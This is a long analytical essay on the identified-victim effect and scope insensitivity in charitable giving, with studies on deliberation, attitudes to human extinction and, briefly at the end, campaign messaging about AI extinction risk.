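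Most of these studies also compare a story about a person with a general description, which may not contain any numbers. They give campaigners a reason to describe the wider causes of a problem, but little evidence about whether to quote the death toll.

### Outside the experiment

Famous rescues show that a single victim can attract a great deal of money, but not that one usually does. In 1987 the public gave more than $700,000 for "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen down a well in Texas, and Small and colleagues mention $48,000 for a dog stranded on a ship near Hawaii. The many appeals for named children that raised very little are rarely written about. Television also showed Jessica's rescue as it happened, which a charity's letter can't do.

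In one field experiment, even very slight identification of the recipients increased real donations. Small and colleagues describe how Small and Loewenstein worked with Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for families in need. Some people read that the charity had already selected the family for a house, and others read that it would select one later. Neither group learned anything about the family, but people gave significantly more when it had already been selected. This supports the identified-victim effect, and the wording can't have made the family easier to picture. But neither version included statistics, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a charity adds them.

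A review of the giving literature by René Bekkers and colleagues in Amsterdam concluded that the identified-victim effect failed in later field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. Lake (2026) describes the review in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*. About 60 per cent of the replications in the review reached the same conclusion as the original study, so this effect is one of a substantial minority of findings that didn't hold up. The review may well include some of the failures described above, in which case it isn't entirely separate evidence.

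The meta-analysis found a higher average correlation for field studies (0.13) than for all studies together, which seems to contradict the review. But researchers use "field" for very different settings. Small and colleagues call their own campus experiments field experiments, although the donors had just taken a survey and were giving away money from the researchers. Regular donors who open an appeal at home are a different population, and they give their own money.

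Karlan and Wood added scientific evidence to a client's story in fundraising letters. The evidence was about how well the programme worked rather than how many people were poor, so their study doesn't settle the question either.

### How much do the figures cost?

Adding statistics probably does reduce giving in some appeals, but 40 per cent is too high as a general estimate. That figure comes from about a hundred people, half of whom read statistics about the wrong countries. The Somalia result is more precise, involved real money and showed a smaller loss, but part of that loss must be due to the missing stories or the constant switching. Hart and colleagues saw no loss when the person was an example of the larger group. For a charity that tells a complete story and adds one or two figures about the same people, the most likely loss is between zero and 10 or 15 per cent of gifts. That range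 is a judgment, because nobody has tested that exact appeal on a large scale.

A charity with a long mailing list could test whether statistics reduce giving by sending the same story with and without them. If about 17 per cent of letters usually lead to a gift, as in Karlan and Wood's mailings, the charity would need about 22,000 letters of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 16 per cent. Many charities send that many every year.

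That would answer the fundraiser's question, but it wouldn't show whether statistics make people respond to scale. An appeal with figures could raise less money overall and still persuade people to give more to larger problems. To find out, researchers would have to vary the figures. Suppose each person receives $20 and reads the same full story about Rokia. Some then read a neutral paragraph about the charity's history, to keep the letters the same length. Others read that 3,000 children in Mali face the same hunger, and the rest read that 3 million do. The invented averages below show the results we would expect under each explanation.

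| What the figures do | Story and neutral paragraph | Story and 3,000 children | Story and 3 million children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Distract from Rokia | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| Make help seem futile | $10 | $9 | $7 |
| Convey the scale | $10 | $11 | $14 |

The spread of gifts in the earlier experiments suggests that about 1,000 people per letter would be enough to detect a difference of $1. It would also help to ask half of them, before they decide, how much they feel for Rokia and how much good they think their money would do. The other half would skip these questions, because Moche and colleagues found that rating feelings first can change what people offer.

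Even if the figures do convey scale, the response could be tiny. If the average gift rose from $11 to $14 when the number of children grew a thousandfold, the charity would raise more per donor, but the scope elasticity would be only about 0.03. In both the Rokia and Somalia experiments, everyone who saw figures saw the same ones, so we can't tell from either whether gifts fell because the appeal contained numbers or because the numbers were in the millions.

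## Does careful thinking raise concern for the many?

Small and colleagues suspected that statistics reduced gifts to Rokia by making people think analytically. When researchers have prompted donors to think harder, the single victim has usually received less and the group about the same. This pattern is a problem for the view that careful thought corrects insensitivity to scale by helping people see that eight sick children matter more than one.

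### Pandas as pictures and as dots

The best-known evidence that calculation raises concern for the many comes from *Music, pandas, and muggers*. Hsee and Rottenstreich asked students at the University of Chicago what they would donate to save either one endangered panda or four. Some students saw a cute picture of each panda, and others saw a dot. Rimtailing (2012), a blog for retailers, reports that students who saw pictures offered an average of $19.49 for one panda and $18.95 for four, an elasticity of about −0.02. Students who saw dots offered $11.67 for one panda and, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Enough Is Enough*, significantly more for four.

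Students who saw a picture of one panda offered two thirds more than those who saw one dot, but students who saw four pictures offered no more than those who saw one, as Hsee and Rottenstreich expected of people who value by feeling. Students who saw dots offered "significantly more" for four pandas than for one, but that is a low standard, since a proportional offer would have been about $47.

In another of their experiments, recounted in *System 1 Is Not Scope Insensitive* (Schley, de Langhe and Long, 2020), some people first described their feelings about emotional topics and others first solved numerical problems. They all then said what they would pay for either five or ten Madonna CDs. The number of CDs affected this amount less among people who had just described their feelings.

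In *When Is More Better?*, Hsee, Rottenstreich and Xiao (2005) list three causes of insensitivity to scale: reliance on feeling, low evaluability and judging options separately. The panda study suggests that reliance on feeling can matter without the other two. Each student saw only one quantity, yet those who saw dots still responded to it, though one and four are easy numbers to judge alone.

The same paper warns that sensitivity to quantity can lead people to choose badly. Someone choosing between a job that pays $60,000 and a more tedious one that pays $70,000 may compare the salaries, take the second and then be bored every day. This is a good reason to trust feeling when choosing a job, because the chooser has to live with the result, but a poor one when the choice is about rescuing others. A donor may feel no happier after saving four pandas than after saving one, even though three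 more pandas survive.

### Ranking amounts instead of ignoring them

Feelings may be more sensitive to quantity than the panda pictures suggest. Pham and colleagues (2015), in *Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment*, argue that feelings rank options without measuring how far apart they are. In one of their tests, people preferred to rank foods when judging taste, but to rate them on a scale when judging how easy they were to prepare. A person who sees a single death toll has nothing to rank it against, which would explain why feelings seem insensitive to scale in most experiments.

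Schley and colleagues describe judgments of three or more options as a mixture of ranking and measuring:

V = (1 − w) × (R − 1)/(N − 1) + w × (x − x₁)/(x₂ − x₁)

Here V runs from 0 for the lowest option to 1 for the highest, R is an option's rank from the bottom, N is the number of options, x is the option's quantity, and x₁ and x₂ are the smallest and largest quantities. The weight w is 0 for someone who only ranks and 1 for someone who only measures. Suppose three disasters kill 100, 1,000 and 100,000 people. Ranking alone puts the middle disaster halfway up the scale, while measuring alone puts it less than 1 per cent of the way up. Someone who gives both methods equal weight would put it about a quarter of the way up, which is roughly 28 times as high as it should be.

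More thought should raise w, and it seems to do so for shoppers. Schley and colleagues asked 821 people to price printers that printed 10, 15 and 30 pages a minute. The middle printer's speed is 25 per cent of the way from the slowest to the fastest. People who saw an eight-second countdown priced it 42 per cent of the way between their prices for the other two. People with no time limit priced it at 35 per cent, which is closer to 25 but still above it, so they too were partly ranking the printers.

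The printers also show how calculation can go wrong. Those speeds amount to six, four and two seconds a page, so the middle printer is halfway between the other two in the time it saves. The hurried buyers came closer to that answer than the careful ones. Numerate donors who favour the project with the better percentage may be making a similar mistake by reasoning carefully from a number that doesn't measure what they care about.

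### Teaching donors about the bias

A more direct approach is to tell people about the identified-victim effect. Small and colleagues tried this with 121 people before they ran the experiment that combined Rokia's story with statistics. Participants could again give away any of the $5 they had just earned. Half first read a short lesson that described the effect and contrasted the money sent for Baby Jessica with the weak response to children who will die in car accidents. Everyone then read either Rokia's story or the statistics on hunger.

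A later experiment with 165 people used priming instead. One group answered questions such as how far an object moving at five feet per minute travels in 360 seconds. The other group wrote down what they felt when they heard words such as "baby". The table gives the average gifts from both experiments.

| What people did first | Gift after Rokia's story | Gift after the statistics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
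| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 | $1.66 |
| Read the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 | $0.10 |
| Answered questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 | $0.89 |
| Solved calculations | $1.19 | $1.54 | −$0.35 |

The lesson almost closed the gap, but mainly by halving the gifts to Rokia. Gifts after the statistics rose by only 9 cents. Small and colleagues concluded that insight, in this case, "seems to breed callousness".

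The evidence for the fall was stronger than the evidence for the lack of a rise. With about 30 people in each group, the true effect of the lesson on people who read the statistics could plausibly have been anything from a fall of 80 cents to a rise of nearly a dollar, which would have made the lesson a success.

It is also unclear what the lesson changed. People who read it didn't report significantly weaker feelings. But among those who read about Rokia, feelings and gifts were less closely related with the lesson than without it (correlations of 0.34 and 0.55). Perhaps people still felt sorry for her but no longer trusted the feeling as a guide to how much to give. The groups were small, though, so the difference between the correlations could be due to chance.

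Some people may have thought the researchers disapproved of large gifts to one child. Small and colleagues checked part of this with another 99 people. Half read a version of the lesson saying that people react more strongly to specific victims, and half read a version saying that people react less strongly to statistics. Average gifts ranged from $1.00 to $1.43 across the four groups, with no significant differences, so the wording probably didn't matter much. But either version could make a donor feel foolish for responding to a photograph, and the experiment had no comparison group that went without the lesson.

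When Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the work of Small and colleagues, they found no gap between gifts to a single victim and gifts to many for the lesson to reduce. A lesson could still reduce gifts to a single victim in some settings, but the $1.47 fall in the original study, which came from about 60 people on one campus, is a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere.

### How much depends on priming

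The priming experiment has a different weakness, which is that it had no neutral group. Solving calculations may have reduced gifts to Rokia, or thinking about babies may have raised them. The first is more likely, because people who had done neither gave Rokia $2.83 and $2.38 on average in the other experiments, close to the $2.34 from the group that thought about babies, though those experiments tested different people on different days.

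Priming research has a poor record. Several famous effects disappeared when larger teams repeated them, and it would be surprising if a few sums about moving objects reliably halved what people give to a starving child. The statistical evidence that the two tasks affected the appeals differently is also modest (p = 0.03). Schley and colleagues list several later studies that agree with the original result on Madonna CDs, using other products and other ways of prompting people to feel or calculate. That helps, but a study that changes the method is a weaker check than an exact repeat, because researchers can blame a failure on the change.

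In 2012 Rand, Greene and Nowak proposed that people are generous by instinct and become more selfish when they reflect. *Thinking, good and bad?* (Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with work by Tinghög and colleagues and by Kvarven and colleagues, in which intuition and deliberation had similar effects on giving. If fast and slow decisions are about equally generous, a brief arithmetic task is unlikely to change giving much.

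These doubts weaken the CD experiment and the calculation task, but not the panda experiment, which varied what students saw, or the lesson, which told people something explicitly. An arithmetic task is also a poor test of careful thinking about victims. Lindauer and colleagues instead gave people an argument for helping distant children, and promised donations went up.

### One child or eight

Moche and colleagues asked people to think about the donation itself. The participants were 245 students in Israel and 655 people in Sweden, most of them students. They read about either one three-year-old with cancer or eight, with names, ages and photographs. Each participant had a chance of winning about $30 (100 shekels or 250 kronor) and decided beforehand how much of it to give.

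A third of the participants went straight to the decision. Another third read an instruction to consider it well and rely only on rational considerations, which the researchers call unguided deliberation. The rest did guided deliberation, in which they rated how much each of four considerations should count: the empathy they felt, the number of children in need, the scope of the problem, and how strongly they identified with the case.

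The Israelis who went straight to the decision gave an average of 64.98 shekels to the single child and 39.20 to the eight. The single child's average fell to 49.74 with unguided deliberation and 43.66 with guided deliberation. The table combines the two kinds of deliberation.

| Sample | One child | Eight children | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, no deliberation (shekels) | 64.98 | 39.20 | −0.24 |
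| Israel, either kind of deliberation | 46.63 | 52.06 | 0.05 |
| Sweden, no deliberation (kronor) | 130.5 | 121.4 | −0.03 |
| Sweden, either kind of deliberation | 111.4 | 132.5 | 0.08 |

Of the changes in these amounts, only the fall for the single Israeli child was significant. The rise for the eight in Israel narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.076). In Sweden neither amount changed significantly, although the share of people willing to give anything to the single child fell from 78 to 68 per cent, a barely significant drop.

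The averages in Moche and colleagues' study don't really support their conclusion that deliberation lowers people's overall willingness to help. Taking the two appeals together, deliberation changed the average gift from about 52 shekels to 49 in Israel and from about 126 kronor to 122 in Sweden, and neither drop is significant. Gifts to the eight rose in both countries. The Swedish figures are compatible with anything from a fall of 14 kronor to a rise of 36 in gifts to the group, so a useful increase remains possible. Claiming that deliberation does nothing for the many would take a bigger sample.

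One Israeli result even suggests that deliberation made people more willing to give to the group. The share willing to give to the eight children was 73 per cent without deliberation and 95 per cent after the instruction to be rational. But it was only 70 per cent with guided deliberation, and there was no such difference between the two kinds of deliberation in Sweden.

The guided version didn't do better even though it mentioned the number of children. Two of its four considerations were about emotion, so it reminded people of reasons on both sides. It may also have reduced giving to the single child. People who have just said that the number of children should count for a lot have a reason to give less when they see that the number is one. Those who see eight have no obvious amount to give, because however long they think, they don't know what they would have given to one.

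The evidence that people favor a single child before they deliberate is also shaky. The Israeli materials came from an experiment by Kogut and Ritov, and a repeat of that experiment in America found no extra help for a single identified child. In Sweden, people who hadn't deliberated were more likely to give to one child than to eight, but the average amounts hardly differed. Swedish participants also found the single-child appeal more realistic, so some of the apparent effect of thinking may be doubt about the eight-child appeal.

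### Thinking with the facts in view

Deliberation has worked better when people can see all the information they need. Cryder, Botti and Simonyan studied donations to eight endangered species. One of them reports in the World Economic Forum's *Why cute trumps needy when it comes to charitable giving* (2017) that the four species people found most attractive (giraffe, zebra, elephant and flamingo) drew almost twice as much money as the other four. According to Moche and colleagues, prompting people to deliberate reduced the bias toward attractive species. Attractiveness had the least effect when people first considered how much looks and need should matter. Bartels found in 2006 that deliberation also reduced the preference for saving a larger proportion of those at risk over saving more lives.

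In both cases people could compare the options, and thinking led them to discount something they wouldn't want to defend. Few people believe that a flamingo deserves help because it is pretty. This kind of deliberation depends on side-by-side comparison, and it is hard to say how much the deliberation adds, because comparison alone moves people towards the larger group.

Thinking can also raise concern when it brings a principle to mind. Small and colleagues describe an experiment by Skitka and colleagues on subsidies for AIDS drugs. When a distracting task left people little capacity to think, both liberals and conservatives gave less to patients they blamed for their illness. Without the distraction, liberals helped those patients as much as the others, while conservatives still gave them less. Reflection helped the blamed patients only among people who believed they should disregard blame.

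Most people say that every life counts equally, so they should be able to make a similar correction for numbers, but when they see only one appeal, they have nothing to correct.

### Structured decisions and discussion

Rating four considerations takes a minute and doesn't commit the donor to anything. Moche and colleagues suggest asking people to name their own considerations instead, or to rank the ones given, which forces them to decide what matters most. They also suggest reminding people of other charities that could use the money, which would make judging a single appeal more like comparing several.

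Officials can go further and turn the considerations into explicit trade-offs. In Erlandsson's experiments, 80 per cent of people chose to treat four patients now over six in a year. That choice makes sense only if a year's delay cuts the value of treating a patient by at least a third. Officials could first ask a panel how much a year's delay should reduce that value. If the panel settled on 10 per cent, six patients next year would count as 5.4 patients now, so treating the six would be worth more. The panel might still prefer the four, but it would have to explain why its earlier answer was wrong. Agreeing on the weights before anyone sees the patients' photographs also makes it harder to choose weights that favour a particular child.

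Group discussion could help in another way, because one member may remember an earlier appeal that the others have forgotten. It could also do harm, for example if a confident member says the problem is hopeless. Researchers could test this by giving groups an appeal for either eight children or 800, letting half of the groups talk, and then collecting each person's decision in private. They would need a large sample, since people who have talked together tend to give similar answers. If the answers within groups of four correlated at 0.5, the experiment would need 2.5 times as many people as one with independent donors.

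### A smaller gap or a smaller sum

If the original results are right, and thinking mainly reduces gifts to the single victim, that is a failure for a charity. Gifts to Rokia fall by $1.47 per donor, while gifts to hungry children elsewhere rise by 9 cents.

Small and colleagues defend the bias because, although money for one famous victim could save more lives elsewhere, much of it might never be given without that victim. They call this a "second best" optimum. Whether they are right depends on what donors do with the money they keep. The lesson did harm if they never donate it, but it may have helped if some of them later give it to a charity that does more good. An experiment that ends when the envelope is sealed would not record those later donations.

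An official with a fixed budget has less reason to worry about the total than about how to divide it, because the money will be spent anyway. If a ministry split $1 million in proportion to the gifts of people who hadn't read the lesson, Rokia's side would get about $710,000, compared with about $520,000 if it used the gifts of people who had. The second split is fairer, and the drop in generosity doesn't reduce the total.

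This is still far from counting lives equally, since Rokia is one girl and the statistics described millions of people. The Israeli figures allow a more exact comparison. If a budget were divided in proportion to the average gifts, the single child would get 62 per cent and the eight children 38 per cent without deliberation. With deliberation, the single child's share would fall to 47 per cent. Counting all nine children equally would reduce it to 11 per cent, so deliberation closed less than a third of the gap.

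## Do these remedies apply to human extinction?

Unlike a donor who reads about eight sick children, someone who reads about human extinction would be one of the victims, so they have a selfish reason to prevent it as well as a charitable one. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley combine published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They put the average American's risk of dying in one of these over the next decade at about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

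People came closest to a proportional response when they were paying for their own safety, so self-interest should help them respond to the probability of extinction. It doesn't give them a reason to respond to the number of deaths, because their own death is equally bad for them whether one other person dies or 8 billion do.

Extinction also leaves nobody to send aid or rebuild. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, points out that people can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but this doesn't help if the children die too. Nobody can learn from an extinction and prepare better for the next one, either. The law professor Jonathan Wiener sees this as the best case for acting in advance, according to *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk.

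When a danger threatens everyone, it can also seem that no one in particular is responsible for dealing with it. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) describes an experiment in which smoke came under the door of a room. People who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but groups of three did so only 38 per cent of the time, even though they were in danger themselves.

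Two further differences cause more trouble for the remedies. The harm may extend to people who will never be born, and experts disagree about how likely extinction is.

### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before. He asked whether the greater difference lies between peace and the first war, or between the first war and the second.

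Parfit expected most people to think the first difference was greater, but he thought the second was "very much greater". The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If civilisation's whole possible history took a day, everything so far would take a fraction of a second. He thought two groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the lost happiness. The second group, who care little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, would mourn the achievements that might have come in later centuries.

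The table applies his question to a world of 8 billion people, and to a version in which the smaller catastrophe kills 80 per cent. The last column shows how many future lives extinction would have to prevent for the second difference to be greater. The calculation counts each future life the same as a present one and assumes that survivors of the smaller catastrophe recover fully.

| Smaller catastrophe kills | Deaths in the smaller catastrophe | Extra deaths if everyone dies | Future lives needed |
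|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.92 billion | 80 million | More than 7.84 billion |
| 80% | 6.4 billion | 1.6 billion | More than 4.8 billion |

Someone who counts every death equally, and counts only deaths, should choose the first difference, so that answer doesn't show the kind of scope insensitivity found in the bird study. It shows neglect only if the person would have counted the future had they thought of it.

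For anyone who does count future lives, the second difference is far greater. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of humanity's potential is 10^16 lives. Even if each counted for a millionth of a present life, losing them all would be equivalent to 10 billion more deaths.

Parfit's question is a joint evaluation, because readers see all three outcomes together, so low evaluability can't easily explain the usual answer. But a comparison draws attention to the differences it states. Here those are percentages of people already alive, and readers have to think of the billion years humanity could still have for themselves.

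### How the public answers

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans about human extinction on its own, and 78 per cent called it bad. On average, respondents also thought that reducing the risk deserved funding more than other areas of government did (5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7).

Schubert and colleagues then showed 1,251 people in Britain three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. They chose 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible, and didn't say what caused the deaths. Participants ranked the outcomes, and those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers describe people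 who chose the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Each participant saw one of five versions. One replaced people with zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilised 80 or 100 per cent of people instead of killing them. A third kept the deaths but asked participants to remember the long-term consequences, explaining that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. The last described that future as better than today in every conceivable way, without war, crime or depression.

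The team repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans, and repeated two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
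| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Among the public and the students, every version raised the share significantly above the plain question, except the sterilisation version in America, which narrowly missed the usual threshold. The percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes differently, who made up 17 per cent of the British sample and a third of the students in the plain version. Some of them may have thought it worse to survive in the ruins than for everyone to die.

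Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths because they feel strongly for the victims, and that they neglect the long term. The British sterilisation result supports this, since removing the deaths doubled the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad. The zebra result could also arise because people already think of zebras as a species and of humans as individuals.

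After a quick reading, The Unjournal, a group that commissions evaluations of research, questioned whether describing a perfect future leads people toward an answer, and whether an online panel's fast answers to hypothetical questions reveal much. The first doubt is a good one, because that version makes the future more valuable as well as easier to remember. The reminder is a better test, though it also hints at an answer. The plain question isn't neutral either, because it describes the deaths and leaves out the future.

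### Neglect or disagreement

After the reminder, half of the British participants and three fifths of the Americans still thought the first difference was greater. Some may have ignored the reminder, but others may have understood it and disagreed. On one philosophical view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist can't be worse off. The philosopher Jan Narveson said he was in favour of making people happy but "neutral about making happy people". For someone who agrees with him and sees no other loss in humanity's end, the first difference really is greater, so their judgment doesn't need a remedy.

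It is hard to say how many people hold that view. In nine experiments with 5,776 people, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (*Population ethical intuitions*, 2022) found that participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the paper for The Unjournal, has only weak confidence in that result, because answers may depend on which populations people can choose between. When the 183 Americans in the extinction study were asked whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better, their answers averaged 4.5 out of 7, just above the midpoint.

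People can also value happy lives and still doubt that the future will contain enough of them. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, participants in one study would create a new world only if it had about 100 happy people for every unhappy one. If many people think this way, that would help explain why the promise of a future without misery changed so many answers.

Counting future lives has uncomfortable implications too. Rendall (2012), in *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, argues that the strongest case for keeping life on Earth going is the value of the additional worthwhile lives. But this seems to imply what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. *Democratising Risk* objects that defining existential risk by the value humanity would lose makes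 the whole field depend on one group's ethics.

A campaign shouldn't assume that everyone who chooses the first difference is bad at thinking about large numbers. To tell neglect from disagreement, researchers could first ask people whether it is a loss if future people never exist, then give half of them the reminder. If neglect is the problem, the reminder should mainly change the answers of people who said yes.

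Shulman and Thornley argue that the interests of people alive today already justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes, so a campaign may not need to settle the matter. They consider a set of American measures costing up to $400 billion that would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average, at $2.2 million each, while the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $7 million or more. Discounting later benefits narrows the gap but doesn't close it, even if only Americans already alive count. The argument's weak point is the 0.1-point estimate, which is the researchers' judgment.

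### A number and a probability

The expected number of deaths is the death toll multiplied by its probability. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, more than the 60 million that Yudkowsky gives for the Second World War. A 10 per cent chance means 800 million. Extinction would kill 8 billion people in either case, so someone who treats the two risks alike is insensitive to probability, not to the number of lives.

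The earlier formula for valuations can include both:

V = aN^b p^c

Here N is the number who would die, p is the probability, b is the scope elasticity and c is the matching elasticity for probability. Someone who judges by expected deaths has b and c both equal to 1. A remedy that raises b may leave c unchanged. For instance, making 8 billion deaths more vivid doesn't help anyone see that a 10 per cent risk is ten times a 1 per cent risk.

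Yudkowsky cites a survey by Carson and Mitchell in which the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people. The amount people would pay rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23, which makes c about 0.22.

In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, the risk consultant Peter Sandman (2016) describes why people struggle with risks that are both awful and unlikely. The awfulness is a reason to take precautions and the low probability is a reason not to worry, so people tend to focus on one and ignore the other. If the chance is very small, they round it down to zero. He adds that people who are torn often push back, so warning them how awful a disaster would be makes them think of how unlikely it is. He bases much of this on decades of consulting, and nobody seems to have tested the last point on extinction.

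A weak response to probability can be reasonable. Cutting the risk of extinction from 10 to 9.9 per cent prevents 8 million expected deaths, and so does cutting it from 1 to 0.9 per cent. A voter who would pay the same for either policy is consistent. Researchers should therefore vary how much a policy reduces the risk, as the air bag study did, and not just the starting risk.

The estimated probability of extinction may also be wrong. Sandman says a 2016 report by the Global Priorities Project put a typical person's risk of dying in an extinction event at over five times their risk of dying in a car crash. The comparison used a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction from the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change. But Stern had only assumed that figure for a model. The Atlantic magazine put the claim in an article's subtitle and later corrected it.

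### Sixth out of eight

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans about extinction on its own, and 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Another 251 Americans ranked extinction alongside seven other issues. On average it came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

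The two questions differ in more than their format, and people tend to agree with statements researchers give them. Still, side-by-side comparison doesn't seem to raise the priority people give extinction here. The ranks also varied more than random picks would have, so many people must have ranked extinction near the top and many others near the bottom.

Participants ranked extinction low even though they didn't think it was almost impossible. The median estimate of its chance within about a century was 5 per cent in the first American sample and 15 per cent among 143 people in China. But the median American participant said the chance would have to be 30 per cent for extinction to be the top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, a 30 per cent chance of extinction means 2.4 billion expected deaths.

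Someone could defend that threshold, though it looks absurdly high, if they think hospital spending reliably saves lives but spending on preventing extinction might achieve nothing. Coleman and colleagues found that 92 per cent of the first American sample thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but they didn't ask how much a given sum would reduce it.

### Applying each remedy

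Side-by-side comparison should work for officials choosing between two ways to reduce the same risk. If one programme cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points and the other by 0.5, the numbers are easy to compare and officials have little else to weigh. Comparing extinction with health care is harder because it draws attention to patients' need for help now, and most people in Erlandsson's experiments put meeting immediate needs ahead of treating a larger number of patients later.

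Coleman and colleagues adapted unit asking in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half were first asked how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. All participants then answered the same question about everyone in the world. Starting with the city lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent. But it barely changed how participants weighed extinction against five other issues. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it.

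Even the lower threshold was far from proportional. A 50 per cent threshold for the city corresponds to 500,000 expected deaths. For the whole world, a 1 in 16,000 chance would give the same number. The city's risk was also separate from the world's, and a separate village lowered ratings in Moche and colleagues' aid experiments. It might work better to ask first about the people of one city who would die in the same global catastrophe.

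Familiar comparisons can also help people understand the probability of extinction. A 1 in 100 chance takes only 100 dots to show, not 25,000, and dots worked best in the air bag study, where people were also judging their own risk of death. Comparisons are less useful for the death toll, because there is no larger population to compare with everyone. For the future, Parfit's day is already a perspective sentence, and it conveys a length of time that few people can picture. It is accurate only if humanity could last a billion years.

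Presenting victims as one group suits extinction unusually well, because the whole group would die. Bartels and Burnett found that people who saw lives as a unit cared more about the proportion saved, so thinking of humanity this way might make the loss of the last 20 per cent seem different in kind. But seeing a group as a unit reduces concern when people think badly of the group. Yudkowsky describes people who would never hurt a child but who say, when extinction comes up, that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. About 7 per cent of Coleman's American participants said extinction within a century would be good.

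A story about one victim is less useful. It could make the danger feel real, but the same story would fit a catastrophe that killed far fewer people. It also draws attention to the immediate deaths, which seem to keep people from thinking about the future. Sandman also warns that people who already find a risk unbearable may go into denial if a message makes it more frightening. A story about someone living centuries from now would at least address the loss of the future, though readers would know that the person was invented.

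The hardest remedy to apply to extinction is showing what one contribution achieves. Coleman's participants rated how far different actors could reduce the risk of extinction, and gave governments 5.8 out of 7 but typical citizens only 3.0. No donor can truthfully be told that $5 prevented an extinction. But the cost of a government programme can be stated per person. Shulman and Thornley's measures would cost about $1,200 per American over ten years and cut each person's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800. These figures make the benefit concrete, but only by treating extinction as a danger to the individual and leaving out everyone else.

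Deliberation gives mixed results. In the British and American samples, people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, but this is only a correlation. Coleman and colleagues tested training in a study of 568 Americans, some of whom spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by its consequences. Most of those trained could do it by the end, but the training hardly changed their threshold for making extinction the top priority (20 per cent, against 22 without training) or the priority they gave it. It did lower their median estimate of the chance of extinction, from 12 to 5 per cent.

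Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed. But on the same scale from −3 to +3, the untrained group in this study averaged −0.68, while the group that hadn't seen the city question in a similar study two months earlier averaged 0.54. With a difference that large, the answers don't look fixed, and they may depend heavily on what people have just been asked. Schubert's reminder did change answers, perhaps because it supplied a missing fact instead of a method. But it changed how people compared two catastrophes, and the study didn't test whether they would then give up anything to prevent the worse one.

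## What have tests of messages about AI extinction found?

Reading about AI extinction makes people more likely to think it could happen. But polls suggest that many people who believe in the danger still rank AI well below health care or the cost of living. Some campaigners want to respond by talking about jobs and children instead, while others think the public should be told plainly about the danger.

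### Two ways to warn people

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for messages about jobs and children rather than extinction. They take extinction seriously and want rules that would make it less likely, but they say people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers they have never experienced. By contrast, a parent can easily imagine a chatbot harming a teenager. Public anger about that kind of harm could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also apply to more dangerous systems.

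Trippenbach and colleagues support this with data on Google searches. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, after news coverage of a 16-year-old whose suicide followed conversations with a chatbot. They acknowledge that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting political action.

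All four researchers work for organisations with an interest in public campaigns on AI. Trippenbach and Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public, and the other two work for the campaign agency Blue State and a policy institute called the Centre for Future Generations.

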